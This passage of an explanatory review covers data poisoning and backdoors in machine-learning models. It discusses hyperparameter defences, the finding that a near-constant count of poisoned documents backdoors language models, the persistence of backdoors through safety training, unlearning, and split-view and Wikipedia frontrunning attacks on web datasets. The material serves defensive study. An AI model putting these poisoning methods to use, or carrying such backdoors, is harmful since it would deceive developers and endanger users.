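This problem is intractable to solve exactly, so the researchers approximated it. In the larger 2023 version, they started with copies of genuine images whose labels they had flipped. They then repeatedly retrained the classifier, each time changing the pixels of the poisoned images to raise V and changing λ to lower it. The training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker controlled up to 35%, and the trusted set had 500 or 1,000.

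The results depended on how the developer chose λ. With no penalty, or with a λ tuned on clean data before the attack and then kept fixed, the test error rose sharply as the attacker added poison. A large fixed λ kept the rise moderate but made the classifier noticeably less accurate when there was no attack. Choosing λ on the trusted set with the poison present avoided most of both problems. With no attack, the classifier was about as accurate as an unpenalised one, and under a heavy attack it did about as well as one with a large fixed λ.

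The best λ increased with α, as in the one-number example. In the 2023 experiments it eventually levelled off, so the penalty could compensate for the poison only up to a point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the damage by holding λ fixed during the attack. They advise choosing λ again whenever the data may have changed.

A larger trusted set did not always help. The tuned classifier had a lower test error with a smaller trusted set on the digit and clothing tasks, but with a larger one on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. A larger set can hurt because the attacker in these experiments also optimises the poison against the trusted set, and learns more about the genuine data when that set is larger. A developer who keeps the trusted set private should fare better.

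These results predate 2025 and cover only two-class problems, with logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers. They show that tuning can reduce the effect of poison when the developer has trusted data and the poison causes errors that show up on that data. Neither condition holds when a developer tunes a language model on web text that may contain a backdoor.

### Learning rates and schedules in language models

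Settings can weaken a backdoor even if no validation score reveals it. In the two-number model, once w is close to 3, each step of size s closes a fraction 2sα of the gap between b and its final value of 20. After n steps, the remaining gap is about

20 · (1 − 2sα)ⁿ

For small s, this depends on the product s · α · n. Halving the learning rate therefore has about the same effect on the backdoor as halving the contamination rate or the number of steps. An attacker can make up for it by planting twice as many examples.

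*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports an experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. In the poisoned pairs, the question ended with a trigger and the answer was in German. They trained for one epoch with a batch size of one, and varied only the number of poisoned pairs and a multiplier that the service applies to its learning rate.

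With a learning-rate multiplier of 16, 20 poisoned pairs (2% of the dataset) were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. Lowering the multiplier to 1 raised the number needed to 90 (9%). This 4.5-fold increase is substantial, but smaller than the two-number model predicts for a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate.

Lower learning rates also made the backdoor harder to plant in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 examples at several constant rates. The attack could still achieve high success across a range of rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at the lower ones. Neither experiment shows how much useful learning a developer would lose by lowering the rate. The clean GPT-3.5 examples, for instance, were English answers to English questions, which the model could already produce. A developer fine-tuning a model to do something new would have to weigh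 slower learning of the new task against slower learning of the backdoor.

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they proceed. The researchers tried a schedule in which the rate fell in a straight line from the usual starting value. When they mixed the poisoned examples randomly into the data, the schedule made little difference. When all the poison came at the end, the attack was much less successful than with a constant rate, because the learning rate was very small by then. A developer can't count on this, since poison normally arrives scattered through the data and shuffling scatters it further.

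The learning rate seemed to have a weaker effect in Pythia. The researchers took three checkpoints from different stages of the model's original training run and trained each on fully poisoned batches, using the learning rate from that stage of the original schedule. All three needed roughly the same number of batches to learn the backdoor, though the results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint, which had the highest rate. But each batch held 1,024 poisoned examples, and that much poison may have hidden an effect that would appear with less.

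The researchers also varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so packing the same examples into fewer steps wastes some of them. If so, larger batches might also make an attack less efficient. But the effect appeared only when a batch contained many poisoned examples, which the researchers don't expect in a realistic attack.

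In all of these experiments, enough poisoned examples still produced a working backdoor. An attacker has to plant more examples when the learning rate is lower, but a search that scores only clean accuracy does not take this into account when choosing the rate.

### Searching for resistance as well as accuracy

A developer can make the search favour settings that resist backdoors by planting a backdoor of their own. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) presents a tool for this. The developer poisons a copy of the data with a trigger they choose, then trains on it with different settings. Because they know the trigger, they can measure the attack success rate as well as clean accuracy.

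The tool measures what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the resistance point, the lowest share of poisoned training data at which the backdoor's success rate rises rapidly. The hyperparameter search then optimizes for both high accuracy and a high resistance point. In tests on image and text classifiers, the settings it found increased resistance to several kinds of backdoor by a factor of three to five and slightly reduced accuracy.

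The developer doesn't know which trigger a real attacker would choose, so the tool uses one that should be easier to learn than any of them, a large patch covering perhaps 5–10% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a real attacker would have no use for a trigger this large, because someone who can change that much of an input can usually fool an unpoisoned model without tampering with the training data. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complicated, so the model should need more examples to learn them, and the measured resistance point should be a cautious estimate.

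This argument is plausible but not a proof. It is based mainly on the size of triggers, and it isn't obvious where a faint pattern spread over the whole image, like the wave in the truck attack, would rank. Accuracy may also fall unevenly. In the two-number model, a penalty that suppressed a rare trigger also suppressed a rare disease, which would barely change average accuracy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the hyperparameters that most affect accuracy differ from those that most affect resistance to poisoning. This helps to explain why tuning can increase resistance with little loss of accuracy, and why a developer who tunes only for accuracy will get a resistant model only by luck.

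Forcing the attacker to use three to five times as much poison helps most where each poisoned example is hard to add, for instance because a website limits how much one account can contribute. It helps less where a tiny amount of poison is enough. *Mithridates* did not test the attack on language models that used 250 documents, but if the same factor applied, the attacker would need 750 to 1,250. For the largest model attacked, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so even five times as many would be less than 0.001%.

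### When only the honest participants change their settings

The largest reported effect of hyperparameters on backdoors comes from federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. Google uses it to improve word predictions on its smartphone keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes.

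An attacker who controls some of the clients controls their training as well as their data. The honest clients all use settings that the server has chosen. If a fraction α of the clients is malicious, and each client takes one step per round, the shared weights change as follows:

θ ← θ − (1 − α) · s_h · ∇F_h(θ) − α · s_m · ∇F_m(θ)

Here F_h and F_m are the losses that the honest and malicious clients minimise, ∇ denotes the gradient, and s_h and s_m are the two groups' learning rates. Ordinary training applies one learning rate to both clean and poisoned gradients, but in federated learning the server can give the clean data more weight by raising s_h alone.

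In the one-number example, suppose the attacker controls 10% of the clients, which hold the value 23, and the rest hold 3. With equal learning rates, the model settles at 5. If the honest clients double their rate, it settles at about 4.05, roughly the same as if the attacker controlled half as many clients. This is why a higher learning rate can weaken a backdoor here, although a lower one did so in the fine-tuning experiments.

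Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that published attacks often used arbitrary settings for the honest clients. In the original test of A3FL, one of the strongest attacks, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant rate, the backdoor was much weaker after the attack and disappeared up to 79% sooner, though clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

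They then varied the honest clients' settings one at a time, using an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. The malicious clients tried a range of settings of their own. The table shows how many percentage points each change to the honest clients' settings took off the highest success rate that each of four attacks could reach.

| Change in the honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
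|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Epochs per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | No clear trend |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Of these changes, momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reduced clean accuracy the most, by up to 24.8 points. More epochs and smaller batches reduced it only a little for most attacks. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and much better resistance. Like a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more epochs help because the honest clients move the shared model further in each round, in this case by taking more steps.

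The server has to announce its settings to every client, so a malicious client can respond to them, for example by raising its own learning rate. In the one-number example, this would restore the original error. In the experiments, attackers gained from adapting only up to a limit, and very high learning rates on malicious clients sometimes destroyed both the model and its backdoor. Letting each honest client pick its own settings would keep them secret, but it is not practical. When Lachnit and Karame tried random choices, the model failed to learn in four out of six cases.

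Finally, they searched for one combination of settings that would work well against all four attacks. The table compares this combination with the settings in the original papers. The new settings were tested against an attacker who tunes all the malicious clients' settings in response. FoolsGold is a defence that the server can apply when it averages the updates.

| Attack and defence | Settings | Clean accuracy during the attack | Attack success during the attack | Average attack success afterwards |
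|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, with FoolsGold | Original | 85.4% | 95.0% | 65.0% |
| A3FL, with FoolsGold | New | 85.5% | 72.8% | 19.9% |
| Chameleon, no defence | Original | 88.9% | 72.3% | 40.1% |
| Chameleon, no defence | New | 84.7% | 12.3% | 10.3% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the new settings stopped Chameleon almost completely. A3FL still worked on nearly three-quarters of triggered images during the attack. Without FoolsGold, the new settings lowered A3FL's success rate during the attack by only 10.3 percentage points.

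Lachnit and Karame measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack ends in which it still works on more than half of triggered inputs. With no defence, the new settings cut the lifespan of A3FL's backdoor by 98.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

They also claim that the settings require no extra computation, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each client now trains for 10 epochs per round instead of 2, which raises the number of local epochs from 494 to 1,640 and more than triples the clients' work.

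The lifespan result depends on the attacker leaving while the honest clients keep training. In the main experiments, the attack lasted 200 rounds and honest training continued for another 4,000. With no new poison arriving, every round of honest training weakened the backdoor further. A higher honest learning rate, more epochs or smaller batches make each round weaken it more.

A developer who trains on one fixed dataset has no such period. The poisoned examples appear in every epoch, and the same learning rate applies to them as to the clean examples. To get a comparable effect, the developer would have to stop using the poisoned data and continue training on clean data.

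## Can more clean data or later training remove the poison?

A developer who suspects that some training data are poisoned, but doesn't know which, could add enough clean data to make the poisoned share negligible. Whether this dilution works depends on the kind of harm.

In the one-number model from earlier, the error is 20α. Adding 900 genuine values to the original 100 cuts α from 5% to 0.5% and the error from 1 to 0.1, so dilution works well. In the two-number model, a lower α only slows the growth of b, the trigger's effect on the prediction, and the extra data give training more time. How far b gets depends on s · α · n, the product of step size, contamination rate and number of steps. One pass through N examples in batches of B takes N/B steps, so

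s · α · n = s · (αN) / B

αN is the number of poisoned examples. If that number stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, each step pushes b about a tenth as hard, but there are ten times as many steps. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, this model therefore predicts that the poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

### The same 250 documents at every size

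In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds, giving 72 models.

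The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

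The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the largest model had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Model size and clean data mostly grew together in these runs. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset some real dilution. The runs on half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper cover a wider one. GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers fitted this formula, in which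 n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same results.

They also name two larger limits. They planted only simple behaviours: writing gibberish, switching language or complying with harmful requests. More complex behaviours may need more poison. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a realistic version of the training that turns a raw model into a product.

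Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a language-model agent issue hidden tool calls (requests to other programs). In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. It often took hold with about 1,000 or more. Success was again predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples.

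In these runs, clean data instead kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden. Adding clean data may therefore help the attacker slightly.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the near-constant count, using a model of a single artificial neuron. As the poisoned share of the training data, α, shrinks, the trigger has to stand out more for the attack to work. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to 1/α^(1/2). If it can learn a separate feature for the trigger, the strength grows only as 1/α^(1/4). Making the poison 10,000 times rarer would then require a trigger 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times. This explains why dilution is a weak defence, but the required strength still depends on the poisoned share, so the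 model doesn't fully account for a constant count.

### Where the share does matter

Poison can also make a language model slightly worse at everything, and adding clean data reduces this damage. In the one-number model, the loss on clean values is (w − 3)², which equals 400α² at the minimum of the training loss. Halving the poisoned share α therefore cuts the loss on clean values to a quarter.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that this square law is what one should generally expect if the training objective is smooth around a well-defined best solution. Their own pretraining runs didn't follow it. They trained pairs of language models, one on poisoned text and one on clean text, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results fitted

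Δ ≈ C · α^k

where k was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

To explain such exponents, they analyse a simplified learner. Each training example concerns one feature, picked at random from a large number. Most clean examples are of modest size but a few are enormous, and a number q describes how rare the enormous ones are. Poisoned examples have shifted labels. The learner limits the influence of each example to a cap, τ. A low cap restrains the poison but discards information from the largest clean examples, while a high cap does the opposite. When the cap is set to minimise the total damage, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each feature:

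| Data for each feature | Error due to poison grows as | Exponent k | For q = 2, cutting α a hundredfold cuts the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | α · τ² | q/(q + 2) | 10-fold |
| Very many examples | (α · τ)² | 2 − 2/q | 100-fold |

When data are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the feature it affects because there are too few clean examples to outweigh it. Lowering α then reduces the number of affected features, but the error on each of them remains large. When data are plentiful, every feature receives some poison along with far more clean data, so lowering α reduces the error on all features.

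The theory qualifies, but does not contradict, the finding that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text, not whether a backdoor worked, and used larger shares of poison than attack studies normally do. Overall quality depends on the share of poison, so a large clean dataset can protect it while a backdoor from 250 documents remains. Their scarce-data case suggests why the backdoor remains, since a rare trigger is like a feature with no clean examples.

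The exact results apply only to the simplified learner. For language models, the researchers hypothesize that limited training time acts as the cap, because a short run ends before the model has fully learned the features that take longest to learn. They warn that the same law may not hold at very small α.

### Training on clean data afterwards

A developer can also continue training a finished model on clean data alone. In the two-number model, this leaves the backdoor unchanged because clean examples don't affect b. In a real network, triggered and ordinary inputs share the same weights, so clean training disturbs the backdoor, but often slowly.

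In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers poisoned Pythia, the open model described earlier, until nearly every triggered prompt made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before. Equally strong backdoors faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been spread through the batches, but the researchers had too few cases to say why.

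Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon became rare. A tester trying approximate triggers would then be less likely to find the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on enough clean data worked better. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. That was thousands of times as many examples as the few dozen poisoned ones needed to create the backdoor.

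Far less data was enough to weaken the backdoor when the training targeted the planted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. With 100 such examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. None of these examples needed to contain the trigger, but the researchers had to know that the backdoor involved German. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of the model.

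### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Developers train nearly every language model further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Any of these stages might remove a particular backdoor by accident, though none is designed to.

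Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that backdoors can survive later clean training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text with 0.1% poison, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. An attack that made the model produce gibberish survived even with 0.001% poison. The attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive.

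In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and then applied standard safety training. According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy they tried, especially on smaller models. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, not by poisoning pretraining data.

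The most complete test so far is from October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Every stage after pretraining used clean data. The trigger was either an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name or a rare string of characters. The table gives the attack success rate after all the clean training, using the more effective of two kinds of poison:

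| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training stages hardly affected the strongest backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which also enabled it to carry out the behaviour it had learned from the poisoned data.

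Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the attack worked in any of them, so these percentages can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce a rate of 92.7%. An 8% chance per attempt may still be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger.

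These experiments also used many poisoned documents. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the success rate was 20.0% at α = 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even 0.0005% amounts to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiments. The earlier result therefore does not establish that 250 documents can plant every behaviour in a finished product.

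In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor that had bypassed refusals over 90% of the time. The backdoor was created by poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Both studies used preference data from the same collection, which Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants.

The results likely differ because the training opposed one backdoor more directly than the other. Training on preference data about harmlessness teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that makes it accept them. The same training teaches little about which commands an agent should run when it sees a certain file path. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the two backdoors also entered at different stages, but the explanation also fits the experiment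 with German questions.

### Unlearning the poisoned examples

A developer who has found the poisoned examples but doesn't want to retrain the whole model can try machine unlearning, which is meant to change a trained model into the one that would have resulted without those examples. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's data from a model on request.

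Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

One attack was designed to lower the overall accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning for three amounts of poison. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2% accuracy.

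| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model against its own earlier outputs on the poison | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
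| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Continued training on the clean images, the simplest method, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps by raising the loss on the poisoned images, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

But continued training on clean data usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, though it kept overall accuracy high. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of such an attack on the image classifier but not on GPT-2, a small language model. A developer who picked a method based on its results against one attack could easily choose the wrong one for another.

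Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces of poison that have no visible effect. They added random noise to some training images and recorded it. After unlearning, the model's responses to small changes in those images were still correlated with the recorded noise, even though most of the unlearning methods had appeared to work well on a standard privacy test.

They offer two explanations for the failures and support them with experiments on simple linear models. One is that poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small amount of computing isn't enough to move them back. The other is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, with the number b in the two-number model as an extreme case. If this is right, effective unlearning has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

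*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports more hopeful results from gradient ascent, which uses the poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned summarisation models on data in which some summaries were hostile, toxic, false or biased. They estimated how strongly each training example influenced the model, checked the most influential for suspicious content, and applied gradient ascent to the examples they flagged. On average this restored 85.3% of the original behaviour, with between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for retraining. When the attacker designed the poison to evade the method, it restored 78–82%.

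These attacks had no trigger, so the bad behaviour appeared in ordinary use and the researchers could see how much of it remained. The study's results therefore don't refute the finding about hidden, targeted attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, also found that the methods' success varied considerably with the type of attack, even when every poisoned example had been identified.

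### What knowing the trigger changes

A developer who knows the trigger can add correctly labelled examples that contain it, which ordinary clean data lack. In the two-number model, these are values of 3 that carry the trigger. If the model is trained on a mixture of these and ordinary values of 3, without the poison, the only best fit is w = 3 and b = 0, which removes the backdoor. For the street-sign classifier described earlier, the added examples would be photographs of stop signs with the sticker on them, labelled as stop signs.

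A developer who knows the trigger can also measure the attack success rate and use it to compare repairs or decide when to stop training. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search may find the poisoned documents.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoning to teach a model a trigger rule that is impossible for others to work out in the strong sense used in cryptography. Poisoning works only if the model can learn the rule from examples in a reasonable amount of computing time, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same procedure. The defender's difficulty is getting those examples, since poisoned data don't come marked as poisoned.

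### Training again on cleaned data

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples removes their influence completely, because the new weights never depended on them. This works against every kind of attack, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's aim. But if a developer fine-tunes someone else's model whose pretraining data was poisoned, repeating the fine-tuning from that same model doesn't remove the poison's influence.

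The cost of removing poison depends on the training stage at which it entered. Repeating a fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples is cheap. Removing poison from pretraining data means repeating pretraining, by far the most expensive part of developing a large model, and every stage after it. Even the 10% budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed for unlearning would be expensive at that scale.

The guarantee also fails if the developer misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated examples that they assumed a developer had found. Finding 80% of them wasn't enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the new model learns the trigger again from the examples that remain. The experiments with language models suggest that 250 poisoned documents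 can be enough, and that many would remain if an attacker had planted 1,000 and a search found three-quarters of them.

Unlearning can do better than retraining in this situation. Goel and colleagues found that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple image backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. The method weakens the weights that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. The undiscovered examples contain the same trigger and probably rely on the same weights, so the backdoor weakens for them too. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Selective Synaptic Dampening does not work in every case, since it was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested.

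Retraining otherwise depends on separating clean from poisoned examples almost perfectly. One common clue is low loss, because models tend to learn poisoned examples more easily. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that some clean examples have an equally low loss, so any fixed cut-off will keep some poison or discard some clean data.

Even a little remaining poison can defeat the cleanup, so a developer may prefer to discard too much data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) takes this approach and looks for a subset that is safe to train on instead of trying to identify every poisoned example. The subset still has to contain almost no poison, and the new model can't learn from any genuine examples left out.

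## Can records of where data came from keep poison out?

Poison is hard to remove after training, so developers have good reason to keep it out of the dataset. One defence is provenance, a checkable record of where data came from and how it was changed. Such records work well against an attacker who swaps an example after someone has vetted it, but much less well against one who publishes poison under their own name, because the record is then accurate even though the example is harmful.

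### Pages that change after someone lists them

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do this with datasets collected from the web.

One route for poison exists because the maintainers of many image datasets publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images. Hosting copies of them would take several hundred terabytes and raise privacy and copyright problems. The index stays the same after publication, but the content at each address can change. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits such changes "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer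 and a later downloader get different content from the same address.

An attacker can control that content cheaply by buying the domain name. Owners only lease domain names, so anyone can buy one after its lease lapses. In August 2022, the researchers checked every domain in ten datasets and calculated the share of images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The table shows the results for six of the datasets. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

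| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images buyable for $1,000 (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
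| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Carlini and colleagues point out that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. This is true of the share of images an attacker can control, but the same money buys control of far more images in the large recent datasets. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for backdoors in language models, the recent datasets are more exposed.

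The researchers tested such an attack by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. An attacker can't edit the captions in the index, so the researchers looked for captions that already suited their purpose. To make the model classify an unrelated photograph as an apple, they took 1,000 buyable images whose captions mentioned apples, 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced each one with that photograph. The attack succeeded for 60% of the ten photographs they tried. A similar attack to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe worked for 90% of them.

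An attacker who buys a domain can poison the data only for people who download it afterwards. To check whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was serving advertisements instead of the original images.

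### Comparing each download with a stored hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, produces a 32-byte number. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

When the maintainer collects an image x, they compute its hash H(x) and store it in the index next to the image's address. Someone who later downloads a file x′ from that address computes H(x′) and discards the file unless the two hashes match. For five billion images, the hashes take up about 160 gigabytes, well under a thousandth of the space the images need.

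This stops split-view poisoning completely if someone runs the check and the hash covers the right data. Both conditions have failed in practice. PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION-5B had a version with hashes of the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

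One reason for the slow uptake is that harmless changes to an image also change its hash. Websites resize, crop and re-encode their pictures all the time. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have thrown away 1.8 million images, nearly all presumably harmless, and kept a third of the original dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

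A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of those images. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers don't consider this a real defence.

The timing of the hashes also matters. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Hashing each image as it was collected would have exposed any replacements made before release, whereas hashing a fresh download on release day could have recorded an attacker's replacements as the originals.

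### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other route is through sites that anyone can edit. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is online when the snapshot program copies the article, the edit stays in that snapshot even if volunteers later revert it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

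The attacker needs to know when the program will reach a given article. Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and a public page showed when each run began. An attacker could therefore estimate

copying time ≈ start of this run + (copying time in the last run − start of the last run)

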